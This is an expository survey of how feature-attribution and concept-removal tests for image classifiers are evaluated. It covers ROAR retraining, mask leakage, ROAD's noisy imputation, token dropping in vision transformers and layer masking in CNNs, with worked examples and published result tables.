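Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets for ROAR and KAR combined and trained five networks on each, 2,700 networks in all. Every training photo also needs an attribution map, which rules out methods that are slow to explain a single image. Hooker and colleagues accept that retraining takes more computation than any other part of the test, but argue that it is necessary because a network treats a fill as uninformative only if it has learned to do so.

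Most later users have worked with smaller images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each. These 120 runs would be too many for ImageNet, so it uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses CIFAR-10 for its ROAR test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* rates ROAR among the more defensible tests, despite the computation it requires, because it controls for the difference between intact and erased images.

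### Redundant features

Redundancy is a harder problem for ROAR. If a dog's eyes identify it as well as its snout does, a network retrained on photos without snouts can use the eyes, and its accuracy may not fall. A correct map could then look no better than a random one. Hooker and colleagues reply that they test removing several different fractions of the pixels, so accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

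Hooker and colleagues concede that retraining isn't enough for a model that ignores some of its inputs, such as a simple decision rule. Suppose two features are identical and the rule uses only the first. A correct map ranks the second as unimportant, but once the first is removed and the model is retrained, the rule can use the second instead. A random ranking might remove both sooner and so appear better than the correct map. Recomputing the map after every round of retraining solves this problem, but it required too much computation at their scale, and they argue that deep networks don't need it.

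Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tried the remedy on text. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a model might rely on "great". Without that word, "liked" still shows that the review is positive. A new map made after retraining should rank "liked" highly, and the next round then removes it. On medical records of patients with diabetes, gradients did better than random only when Madsen and colleagues recomputed the maps.

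They also reused the toy data, ranking its 16 features by the weights of a linear model. Recomputing the weights after each step gave the same accuracy curve as the correct order, while ordinary ROAR did worse. Recomputing helps find all the features that could predict the label, but after the first step the maps describe the retrained models rather than the model the researcher set out to explain.

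### Testing a different network

Even without redundancy, ROAR measures the accuracy of networks that did not produce the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, either those pixels were uninformative to the original network or other pixels contain the same information.

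In the published NeurIPS reviews (2019), one reviewer gave an example that shows the weakness of this defence. Pictures of handwritten digits have a small decoy pattern in the corner that also reveals the digit, and a network trained on them uses only the corner. A faithful map highlights the corner, so ROAR erases the corner from every picture. The new network then classifies the pictures using the digit itself and remains accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score. A map that highlighted both the corner and the digit would score better, even though the original network never used the digit.

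Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that ROAR changes both the model and the data, so its results may mislead researchers about the model they use. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly treats ROAR as a guide to a dataset's key features, and treats tests that erase pixels without retraining as measures of one model. Madsen and colleagues also accept that their version evaluates a type of model on a task and cannot evaluate a single trained model.

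*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which variables matter for a model's accuracy, not which ones matter for a specific prediction. A good score over thousands of dog images therefore doesn't show that the map for any one of them is correct.

### Why a unit has no counterpart after retraining

ROAR can't be used to test a single unit, because a removal test compares two activations of the same unit and ROAR trains a new network from new random weights. A channel that responded to snouts in the old network might respond to wheels in the new one. Searching the new network for a matching unit wouldn't help, because if every snout is missing from the training photos, the network can't learn a snout detector.

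ROAR also needs a correct label for each image, but there is no correct label for a unit's activation. A researcher could instead train a new network to predict the old unit's activation from photos with the snouts removed. But the new network could make good predictions from the eyes even if the old unit responded only to snouts, so the experiment would again measure only co-occurrence.

ROAR can show how much information about the label is lost when certain pixels are removed. This can understate or overstate a unit's reliance on a concept. A unit may depend entirely on snouts, but if dogs are easy to recognise without them, retraining would hide that dependence. Conversely, if snouts are essential for telling two breeds apart, accuracy would fall after retraining even when the unit responds only to fur and erasing the snout has no effect on it.

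Cai and colleagues propose a test that takes less computation and keeps the original hidden units. They freeze all the hidden layers and retrain only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. On CIFAR-10 with a random 90 percent of the pixels removed, accuracy was 19.12 percent with this method, compared with 42.17 percent when they adjusted all the layers of the existing network and 63.34 percent when they trained a new one. They used less data and shorter training for the first two than for the new network, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that much of the accuracy regained by retraining depends on changing the hidden units.

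Freezing those units keeps them the same during retraining, but it also preserves their responses to the fill. The new final layer can learn to compensate for the distorted activations but can't correct them. To reduce the distortion, the network would have to learn to handle erased regions before anyone chooses a unit to study, for example by training on randomly masked photos from the start.

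## What the shape of the erased region gives away

Training on photos with erased regions can teach a network to ignore a grey fill, but the network can also learn from the shape of the grey area. If a researcher cuts a bird out of a photo along its outline, the hole is bird-shaped, and a network may recognise the bird without receiving any of its pixels. This is called mask leakage, where the pattern of missing pixels gives information about the image's class.

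Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, where they tested L2X on handwritten digits. L2X trains two networks together. The first receives the whole picture and chooses which pixels to keep, and the second classifies the digit from those pixels alone. When the first network could keep only one pixel, the second still classified 96 percent of the digits correctly. One pixel shows far too little of a digit for that, so the first network had in effect classified the digit and encoded its answer in the pixel's position, for example by keeping one particular pixel whenever the digit was a 3 and a different one whenever it was a 7. Jethani and colleagues warn that the networks ROAR retrains can learn codes like this too.

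### Separating the mask from the kept pixels

Ordinary attribution methods don't learn such codes on purpose, but their maps still depend on what is in the image. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate what the mask reveals from what the kept pixels reveal. They use mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the filled image, then

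I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where the vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the class information in the filled image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is what the filled image adds for someone who already knows the mask, and this is what ROAR is meant to measure. The second term is what the mask reveals by itself. The third is what the mask would still add for someone who already has the filled image, so it is large when the fill hides the mask well.

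Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem using a network that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. If both positions are equally common, the answer carries one bit of information. Suppose the mask covers the object exactly and the background contains no clues.

| Fill | Image, given the mask | Mask alone | Mask, given the image | Class information left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
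| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit |
| One that hides the mask perfectly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits |

If the erased region is filled with grey, a retrained network can answer correctly every time just by finding the grey patch. ROAR would then give the attribution map a poor score, even though the map marked exactly the right pixels.

Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on masks from CIFAR-10 photos. The masks showed only which pixels an attribution map had ranked highest, without their colours or brightness. When the masks came from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network's accuracy reached almost 80 percent, compared with about 85 percent for a network trained on the photos themselves.

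They also trained a small network to distinguish filled pixels from original ones. This network made almost no mistakes when the fill was the dataset's average colour, so a network retrained for ROAR could recover the mask too. Neither experiment shows how much of ROAR's accuracy comes from the mask, because a retrained network can also use the remaining pixels.

### Filling pixels from their neighbours

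A good attribution map has to mark the object, so its mask will usually contain information about the class. Rong and colleagues therefore tried to make the mask harder to find. Their fill, noisy linear imputation, works in four steps:

1. Write an equation for each missing pixel that sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each.
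2. Insert the values of the neighbours that are not missing.
3. Solve all the equations together, because adjacent missing pixels appear in each other's equations.
4. Add a little random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels as exact averages.

Suppose one pixel is missing, its direct neighbours have brightnesses of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and its diagonal neighbours have brightnesses of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Before noise is added, the estimate is 2.1/6 + 1.8/12 = 0.5. If two adjacent pixels p and q are missing, the equations might be p = 0.4 + q/6 and q = 0.3 + p/6, which give p ≈ 0.46 and q ≈ 0.38.

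In a large hole, most of the missing pixels have no known neighbours, so their values depend on the colours at the rim. The fill is a smooth, slightly grainy blend with no hard border, but it lacks the texture of fur or grass. The network used to detect filled pixels did much worse on this fill than on the average colour, but the missing pixels in that test were scattered at random. A smooth patch the size of a snout would probably be easier to detect.

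### Faster and more consistent rankings

Rong and colleagues' benchmark, ROAD (Remove and Debias), erases pixels with noisy linear imputation and measures the network's accuracy without retraining it. They tested it with eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, erasing either the most or the least important pixels first. The table gives the correlation between the resulting rankings of the methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

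| Rankings compared | Average colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With the new fill, retraining barely changed the rankings, so they concluded that it was unnecessary. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, about 99 percent less than the 3,903 seconds it took with ROAR.

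The results were weaker on Food-101, which has larger photos. With retraining, the correlation between the two orders of erasure rose from −0.26 to 0.26 when noisy linear imputation replaced the average colour. Without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' scores were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. Skipping retraining still seemed safe, because the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.81 in either order of erasure.

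ROAD is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses it to check for leakage on ImageNet. When the most important pixels were removed first, the new method and a competing method differed by only about 0.001 to 0.003 on two of the three networks, while the standard deviation between runs was up to 0.003.

ROAD's fill could also be used to test a single unit, since the network stays the same. Rong and colleagues tested the fill only on class predictions.

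### A better score from a less informative map

Song and colleagues argue that a good score on ROAR or ROAD doesn't necessarily mean that a map describes the model well. They begin with an image of two pixels, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct label is simply the value of the first pixel. The attribution map gives a score of 2 to the pixel that supposedly matters to the model and 1 to the other, so it is (2, 1) for half of the images and (1, 2) for the rest. ROAR replaces the higher-ranked pixel with 0 and trains a new network:

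- If the map is (2, 1), the first pixel is gone and the network can only guess, so its accuracy is 50 percent.
- If the map is (1, 2), the first pixel is still there and the network can reach 100 percent.

The average is 75 percent. If we replace the first pixel's score in each map with the sum of that map's two scores, and the second pixel's score with the sum minus 0.5, both maps become (3, 2.5). ROAR now always erases the first pixel, and accuracy falls to 50 percent. The new map gets a better ROAR score, although it is the same whatever the model does and so contains no information about the model.

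The example is contrived. A model that relied on the second pixel could only guess the label, and the new scores happen to be higher for the pixel that determines the label. But the example proves that a ROAR score can improve while a map loses all its information about the model.

To see whether something similar happens with real maps, Song and colleagues smoothed them with either a Gaussian filter, which blends each value with those around it, or max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby. Neither method uses the photo or the network, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, neither can add information about the model to the map.

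Each benchmark had 81 comparisons, covering three collections of images, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Max-pooling improved the ROAR score in 74 comparisons and the ROAD score in 76. The Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 and the ROAD score in 78. So hiding the mask better, as ROAD does, didn't remove the advantage of smooth maps.

Smooth maps have this advantage because they erase solid areas. In Song and colleagues' test on bird photos, erasing solid areas reduced accuracy far more than erasing scattered pixels. Erasing a random rectangle covering 10 percent of the photo reduced accuracy to 66 percent, nearly as much as erasing 90 percent of the pixels at random.

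Across the unsmoothed maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal rate. Grad-CAM was an exception in that smoothing its already coarse maps had no clear effect.

The theorem doesn't show that smoothing makes a map worse. Blurring a grainy photo adds no information about the scene but can make it easier to recognise, and smoothing might likewise improve the ranking in a noisy map. But such an improvement can't explain why a random rectangle scores so much better than random pixels, since neither depends on the model. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's smoothness alongside its score, and they don't advise abandoning either benchmark.

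### Shifting the image instead of erasing pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, avoid making holes. They object that all-or-nothing erasure can miss differences in how strongly a map scores each pixel. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in their first pixel and by 2 in their second. One map gives these pixels scores of 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. The first map describes the difference correctly, but ROAR gives both maps the same score because a retrained network can tell the images apart as long as either pixel remains.

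GOAR subtracts the whole attribution map from the image, which changes each pixel in proportion to its score. It then adds a little noise and removes it with a diffusion model, which brings the image closer to natural ones, and trains a new network on the altered images. Subtracting too much can make the classes distinguishable again, so GOAR counts every image that the network has misclassified at any subtraction strength tried so far.

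Park and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which two classes differed equally in all 64 features. They added increasing amounts of noise to the correct attribution. GOAR's scores got worse as the noise increased, while ROAR and ROAD gave the good and bad attributions the same score.

When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every attribution method they tested did worse than a random one. The retrained network had learned grid-like patterns left by the subtraction, so even an image without holes can leak information. The diffusion step takes three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10. It may not remove broad, smooth traces of the map.

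GOAR can't replace a concept-removal test. Subtracting a map from a photo of a dog doesn't produce a photo of the same dog without a snout, and the test still requires a new network. Park and colleagues accept that erasing pixels is reasonable for ranking individual pixels.

### Holes shaped like objects

A concept-removal test normally uses the original network, which hasn't been trained on arbitrary codes like the pixel positions in L2X. But it has learned what birds and sunglasses look like, and may recognise them from an outline alone.

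Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this by erasing objects from ImageNet photos along their outlines. For comparison, they cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner of the image, which kept the area and the fill the same but broke up the shape. ResNet-50 was less accurate on T-shirts with the broken masks, even though those masks uncovered parts of the shirt. The shape of the hole was apparently a better clue than the visible parts of the shirt.

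The colour of the fill can strengthen the clue. Sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey, so filling their outlines with these colours almost redraws them. The network then keeps its prediction, and a researcher may underestimate how much it relied on the erased object.

The test can also make the opposite error and overstate the network's reliance on what was erased. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out birds in images, ResNet-50 often classified prairie grouse as black grouse, and bee eaters as kites or vultures. The correct prediction disappeared partly because the hole looked like another bird.

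Training with grey regions didn't fully solve the problem, because a ResNet-50 trained this way still seemed to use the outlines of sunglasses and megaliths.

These results are for classes, but the same could happen with the dog-snout unit. If its activation stays high when grey fills the exact outline of the snout, the unit may not need the snout's colour or texture, but it could still depend on the snout's shape, which the test didn't remove.

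### Boxes, margins and superpixels

Erasing a rectangular box around an object hides its outline, but the box's size can still be a clue to the object's class. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained a network on objects against black backgrounds, sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, and tested it on photos with the object's box erased. The network had never been trained on backgrounds, yet its accuracy was about 23 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing. They attribute the above-chance accuracy to the size of the box. A network trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds reached only about 15 percent.

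A box also erases whatever is next to the object. A box around sunglasses may cover the nose, which makes it hard to tell whether the network uses sunglasses or noses. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a rectangle may itself look like a box or a crate.

Another option is to dilate the mask, which means enlarging it by a fixed margin. This obscures the details of the outline, but larger objects still leave larger holes.

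In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) show how strongly a network can respond to the size of a mask. They trained networks to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, from photos in which only the optic disc was visible. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC was 0.78 with the normal masks. When they enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to a perfect 1.0.

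The best margin also depends on the task. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compared margins of 15 and 50 pixels around the lungs, hiding everything beyond the margin. The wider margin helped identify normal X-rays but involved a trade-off with recognising specific abnormalities.

Superpixels reveal the shape of an erased object, as exact masks do, because their borders tend to follow the edges of objects. Erasing every superpixel on a dog's snout leaves a hole that closely matches the snout. Large square patches reveal the shape less precisely but erase more of the surroundings.

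### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget and colleagues also trained networks to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They used intact X-rays and four masked versions. The masks removed either the lungs or everything else, and followed either the lungs' exact outline or a box around them.

A model trained and tested on X-rays with a box over the lungs still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60. A radiology resident who examined X-rays without visible lungs found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease.

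Networks trained on intact X-rays also did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible. The outline of the lungs can't be the whole explanation, because the networks also did well with boxes. Some of the information probably came from structures beside the lungs. For example, the heart is visible when an exact mask removes the lungs, and it is the main evidence for an enlarged heart, one of the five conditions. The networks also used pacemakers, which are common in patients with heart disease but don't cause the heart to enlarge.

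These results show that the networks could often classify an X-ray without the lungs, not that they ignored the lungs in intact X-rays. Similarly, a network that recognises dogs by either snout or ears can still recognise one whose snout is missing.

### Matching the shape of a comparison

A researcher who erases a snout can compare the result with a control erasure elsewhere in the photo. The control should be a single region of the same size and shape as the snout. If the snout covers 10 percent of the image and the control removes 10 percent as scattered pixels, the snout may seem important merely because a solid hole does more damage.

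Moving the snout mask onto the lawn meets both conditions, but it also creates a snout-shaped hole there. If the unit responds to that outline, its activation could stay high in both photos. Breaking the mask on the lawn into a few large pieces, as Balasubramanian and Feizi did with theirs, would help to test for this. If the activation then falls, the unit was probably responding to the shape of the hole.

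## Skipping the region instead of filling it

However well a fill blends in, it gives the network pixels to respond to. A vision transformer does not need a fill, because it can run with some of its tokens left out. Jain and colleagues erased regions by leaving out the corresponding tokens, a method called token dropping.

### How token dropping works

For a photo of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure has four steps:

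1. Cut the photo into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. Convert each patch into a token and add a position code, a set of numbers that encodes where the patch was.
3. Delete the tokens of the patches in the erased region.
4. Run the attention layers on the remaining tokens and the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and from which the network computes its class scores.

Position codes have to be added before any patches are deleted. Otherwise the network would process the remaining patches as if there were no gap between them.

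In an attention layer, each token takes in a weighted average of what all the tokens carry. The layer first computes a score s for each token and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

shareⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

Suppose the class token attends to three patches. The snout has a score of 2 and a value of 10, the ears have a score of 1 and a value of 4, and the lawn has a score and value of 0. We either black out the snout or drop its token. The blacked-out patch is still a token, and here it has a score of 1 and a value of −3.

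| Snout | Share of snout or fill | Share of ears | Share of lawn | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 7.6 |
| Blacked out | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Dropped | none | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

The black patch keeps 42 percent of the attention and lowers the average. Even if its value were 0, the average would be only 1.7, because the patch would still take attention away from the ears. When we drop its token, its share of the attention goes to the ears and the lawn.

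That redistribution triples the ears' share of attention, so a unit that responds to ears could become more active when the snout disappears. In a natural photo without a snout, something else would fill that part of the scene and take some of the attention. Token dropping therefore removes the fill, but it doesn't produce the natural snoutless image that would be the ideal comparison.

Researchers can get the same result without deleting anything by using an attention mask, which adds minus infinity to the scores of the erased tokens. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those tokens get no share. *Cloak* (2026), which describes a way to hide a robot's gripper from the network that controls it, uses such a mask and notes that it is equivalent to dropping the tokens while keeping the sequence the same length. The two are equivalent only if the mask applies in every attention layer and any later step that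 averages over tokens also skips the masked ones. The mask must also come before the softmax. If we set the snout's share to zero afterwards, the other shares stay at 0.24 and 0.09, and the average is 1.0 instead of 2.9 unless we rescale them.

### What happened to a transformer's predictions

Jain and colleagues dropped tokens in ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million weights, and compared it with ResNet-50, which has 26 million. They removed the same patches from the same photos in the same order for both models.

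With half the patches removed at random, ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the 1,000 classes, without over-predicting crossword puzzles or mazes. It kept most of its original predictions even when large parts of the photo were missing. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. For the flatworm photo that ResNet-50 had labelled a jigsaw puzzle, ViT-S predicted either "flatworm" or "sea slug".

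The pattern was the same for a smaller pair of networks, ViT-T and ResNet-18, and for CIFAR-10 photos enlarged to 224 pixels.

LIME explanations also improved. They no longer depend on the fill colour, because there isn't one, but this doesn't show that they are right. The ablation test is more informative. On ResNet-50, LIME's explanations had done no better than random lists. On ViT-S, erasing the patches ranked highest by the network's own explanation changed predictions fastest. Erasing those ranked highest by the explanation from another ViT-S, with different random starting weights, came second. Erasing patches chosen by ResNet-50's explanations or by random lists changed few predictions. This is the order one would expect if the explanations described the network they came from.

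A transformer trained on complete photos has never processed an incomplete set of tokens, so dropping some of them could still be off-distribution. To test this, Jain and colleagues trained another ViT-S with half the patches missing from each training photo. It behaved much like the original when they dropped tokens, whereas the same kind of training changed ResNet-50's behaviour a great deal. They conclude that researchers can test the original transformer without retraining it.

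### How much of the gain comes from dropping

The main comparison, between a transformer with dropped tokens and a CNN with black patches, changes both the architecture and the way regions are removed. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues added a ViT-S with black patches. It did much better than ResNet-50 on all three of their measures (the spread of predictions, the share that stayed the same, and how closely new predictions were related to old ones). Dropping the tokens improved the results further. So part of the advantage over the CNN comes from the transformer itself or from how they trained it, rather than from token dropping.

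The experiment can't separate the effects of architecture and training, because the two networks' training recipes differed, even though both saw only cropped and mirrored photos. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) suggests that architecture and training both matter. It tested versions of CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with captions, on partly hidden vehicles. Transformers did substantially better than the other networks when the covering was scattered over the image, but robustness also depended on how the networks were trained.

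Transformers aren't immune to black patches either, as the brain scan that switched from "tumor" to "healthy" showed.

### Medical images, where masking helped little

Sridhar and colleagues found much smaller benefits from skipping patches. They trained a larger transformer, ViT-B/16, on three collections of medical images and erased up to fifteen sixteenths of each image. They measured the bias as KL divergence, which is 0 when the class frequencies don't shift.

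| Images | Black patches | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.140 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.150 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.154 |

The attention mask reduced the bias by 12 percent on chest X-rays and 18 percent on breast tissue, but increased it on brain scans. The study's own method, a correction fitted to the network's outputs, brought the bias below 0.01 on all three.

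They also tested XGBoost, a program for tabular data with built-in handling of missing values. On a table of breast cancer cases, the bias was 0.102 when they filled the gaps with averages and 0.213 when they used the built-in handling, so a model's own way of representing missing values is evidently not always neutral.

These results suggest that skipping a region doesn't solve the problem for every transformer. But the measure may exaggerate the remaining bias on medical images. If most of a brain scan is missing, the tumour is often missing too, so "healthy" is a reasonable prediction. ImageNet has no class that means "nothing here", so losing content doesn't push a model's predictions towards one answer in the same way.

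### CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3

Many researchers now study units in general-purpose image encoders rather than in ImageNet classifiers. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) tested several of these encoders by setting the columns for chosen tokens to zero in the attention matrices, so that other tokens could not draw on them. They used 5,000 ImageNet photos and reported the area under the accuracy curve relative to each network's original accuracy, so 1 would mean no loss. The table compares masking tokens at random with masking the most influential ones first, which they ranked using the attention shares.

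| Networks | Random tokens | Most influential tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| DINO | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

DINO and DINOv2 learn from images without labels. In all four families, masking random tokens did far less damage than masking influential ones. In ResNet-50, by contrast, blacking out random patches did more damage than blacking out salient ones. The two experiments chose their important patches differently, but one would expect this reversal if the missing tokens themselves cause little disruption.

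Erel and colleagues left the class token and DINOv2's register tokens unmasked, because accuracy collapsed when they masked them. Register tokens are extra tokens that don't correspond to any image patch. *DINO-QPM* (2026) explains that vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image in patches that contain little of interest, and that registers provide a separate place to store it. In a network without registers, a patch of plain lawn may store this information. If a researcher drops lawn tokens as a control for dropping snout tokens, the unit's activation could change because the network has lost storage space, even if the unit doesn't respond to grass.

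DINOv3, a newer version, loses little accuracy when given a shorter sequence. In *REDI*, Im, Diem and Mandl (2026) reduced its 201 tokens to 107 before the first attention layer, without retraining it. When they kept the patches that had received the most attention, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 83.5 to 82.6 percent. However, they merged the other patches into the remaining tokens instead of discarding them, so some of the content survived. The result therefore doesn't show how well DINOv3 performs when that content is removed completely, as a removal test requires.

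When Im and colleagues also used each photo's correct label to decide which patches to keep in the same experiment, accuracy rose to 84.7 percent, higher than with the complete photo. The choice of patches can therefore push a network towards a class even when every remaining pixel is real.

Training on incomplete images seems to matter most when very little of the image is left. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with a version trained on masked images. Once more than 20 percent of the image was hidden, the masked-trained version was only about 0.7 percent better. With over 80 percent hidden, a third network, DREAM, was more than six times as accurate as ordinary CLIP, but DREAM had also learned to generate images, so masking may not explain all of its lead. Erasing a snout usually leaves most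 of the photo in place, and in that range ordinary CLIP loses little compared with the masked-trained version.

Token dropping has not replaced fills, even in work on transformers. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) ranks attribution methods for vision transformers by setting patches to zero. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, blurs the selected regions and runs the whole altered image through the encoder again.

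### Whole patches only

Researchers can only drop whole tokens, and concepts rarely line up with the patch grid. Jain and colleagues drop every patch that the erased region touches. On a grid of 16-by-16-pixel patches, a snout 20 pixels wide and 20 pixels high covers 400 pixels but touches between four and nine patches, depending on its position. Dropping those patches removes 1,024 to 2,304 pixels, which may include the eyes.

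*Cloak* instead masks a patch only if more than half of it lies in the erased region. This rule can fail in the opposite direction. If the same snout is centred on a corner where four patches meet, it covers 39 percent of each, so the rule would leave all four in place.

Some newer models have coarser tokens. *SpurLens* (2025) applies token dropping to Qwen2-VL, an image-and-text model that combines its 14-pixel patches into larger tokens. The smallest region the method can drop is therefore 28 by 28 pixels, and the dropped region is always at least as large as the object's mask.

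Methods that drop one token at a time can miss a concept that covers several patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* scores each of 196 tokens by the effect of removing it alone, and a token scores zero if the prediction doesn't change. If the network can recognise the snout from any one of its patches, all of them could score zero. *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models* (2025) removes tokens cumulatively, looking for the most critical one at each step, which can reveal patches that matter only in combination.

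Dropping also cannot partly erase a patch, because each token is either kept or removed. Fong and Vedaldi's method adjusts a mask gradually and needs partly erased patches along the way, so Jain and colleagues could not use it with token dropping.

Dropping tokens may still reveal the shape of the missing region. Balasubramanian and Feizi expected token dropping to make a transformer insensitive to both the colour and the shape of the mask. They must be right about colour, but the remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the gaps in those positions still trace the outline of the missing object at the resolution of the patch grid. This outline is much cruder than a snout-shaped patch of grey and creates no edges for the network to detect, but a large object with a distinctive shape could still be recognisable from it.

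### Reading a unit when its token is gone

A unit in a transformer has a separate activation at every token. Suppose the snout covers four tokens, and the unit's activation is 8 at each of them and 1 at each of the other 192. If we drop the four tokens, the highest activation falls from 8 to 1 and the average from 1.14 to 1.

Both falls happen even if nothing changes at the remaining tokens, because we have deleted the places where the unit was active. They don't show why it was active there. Attention brings information from the whole photo to every token, so the unit's activity at the snout's position could have been a response to the eyes. Dropping the snout removes both its pixels and the place where we read the response.

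An attention mask keeps the erased tokens in the sequence, but reading the unit there doesn't help, because those tokens still carry information about the snout. The mask stops tokens from drawing on the snout through attention, but the transformer's residual connections still add each token's previous contents to the output of each layer.

Reading the unit at a token that exists in both versions, such as the class token or a patch near the snout, is safer. This works for units that gather information from elsewhere in the image. If a unit is active only on the snout, the test has to replace the snout with something. Jain and colleagues and Sridhar and colleagues report results only for predicted classes, which avoid this problem because they come from the final layer.

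### Layer masking for convolutional networks

Balasubramanian and Feizi devised a counterpart for CNNs, called layer masking. A CNN can't leave out pixels, but it can keep track of which positions are missing and treat them differently in each layer. Every layer receives its usual input together with a mask, and handles them as follows:

1. Set the masked positions to zero.
2. Fill the masked positions next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours. Repeat this, moving inwards, until the filled strip is at least as wide as the layer's filter.
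3. Apply the filter to the result.
4. Make a new mask for the output, in which a position counts as visible if the filter covered at least one visible position there.

The filling in step 2, called neighbour padding, prevents artificial edges. In the earlier edge-filter example, it would set the three erased pixels to 0.6, the value of the surrounding pixels, so the filter's response would be 0 everywhere.

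Step 4 would gradually close the hole. In this example, the filter narrows it from three positions to one. Discarding every output that touches the hole would instead shrink the visible part of the image until nothing was left. ResNets largely keep the hole from closing through their shortcuts, which add a layer's earlier input to its later output. Where the two are added, layer masking counts a position as visible only if it is visible in both, which restores the hole.

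Near the end of the network, a CNN averages each filter's responses over all positions. Layer masking divides this average by the fraction of positions that are visible. If a filter's response is 2 at three visible positions and 0 at a fourth, masked position, the plain average is 6/4 = 1.5, and dividing by 0.75 brings it back to 2.

With layer masking, ResNet-50 was still over 70 percent accurate when half of an image's 16-pixel patches were removed at random. The area under its accuracy curve was 0.577, versus 0.181 with black patches. Removing the most salient patches first reduced the area to 0.484, so losing important patches now did more damage than losing random ones, as it should.

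Neighbour padding accounts for much of the improvement. Averaged over several patch shapes and removal orders, the area was 0.440 for grey fill, 0.450 for layer masking with zeros instead of neighbour padding, and 0.560 for the full method. Partial convolution, a similar technique from inpainting, gives extra weight to outputs at the border of the hole. It scored only 0.192 on random patches because it amplifies the edge artifacts and relies on training the network to handle them.

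The method doesn't suit every network. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for random patches.

| Network | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.181 | 0.449 |
| DenseNet | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.288 | 0.609 |
| MobileNet-v3, grey regions in training | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet, grey regions in training | 0.661 | 0.561 |
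| ResNet-50, grey regions in training | 0.723 | 0.605 |

Networks trained on images with grey regions did better when the erased region was filled with grey than when it was skipped. Skipping changes the computation in every layer, which disrupts these networks' predictions more than a familiar fill does.

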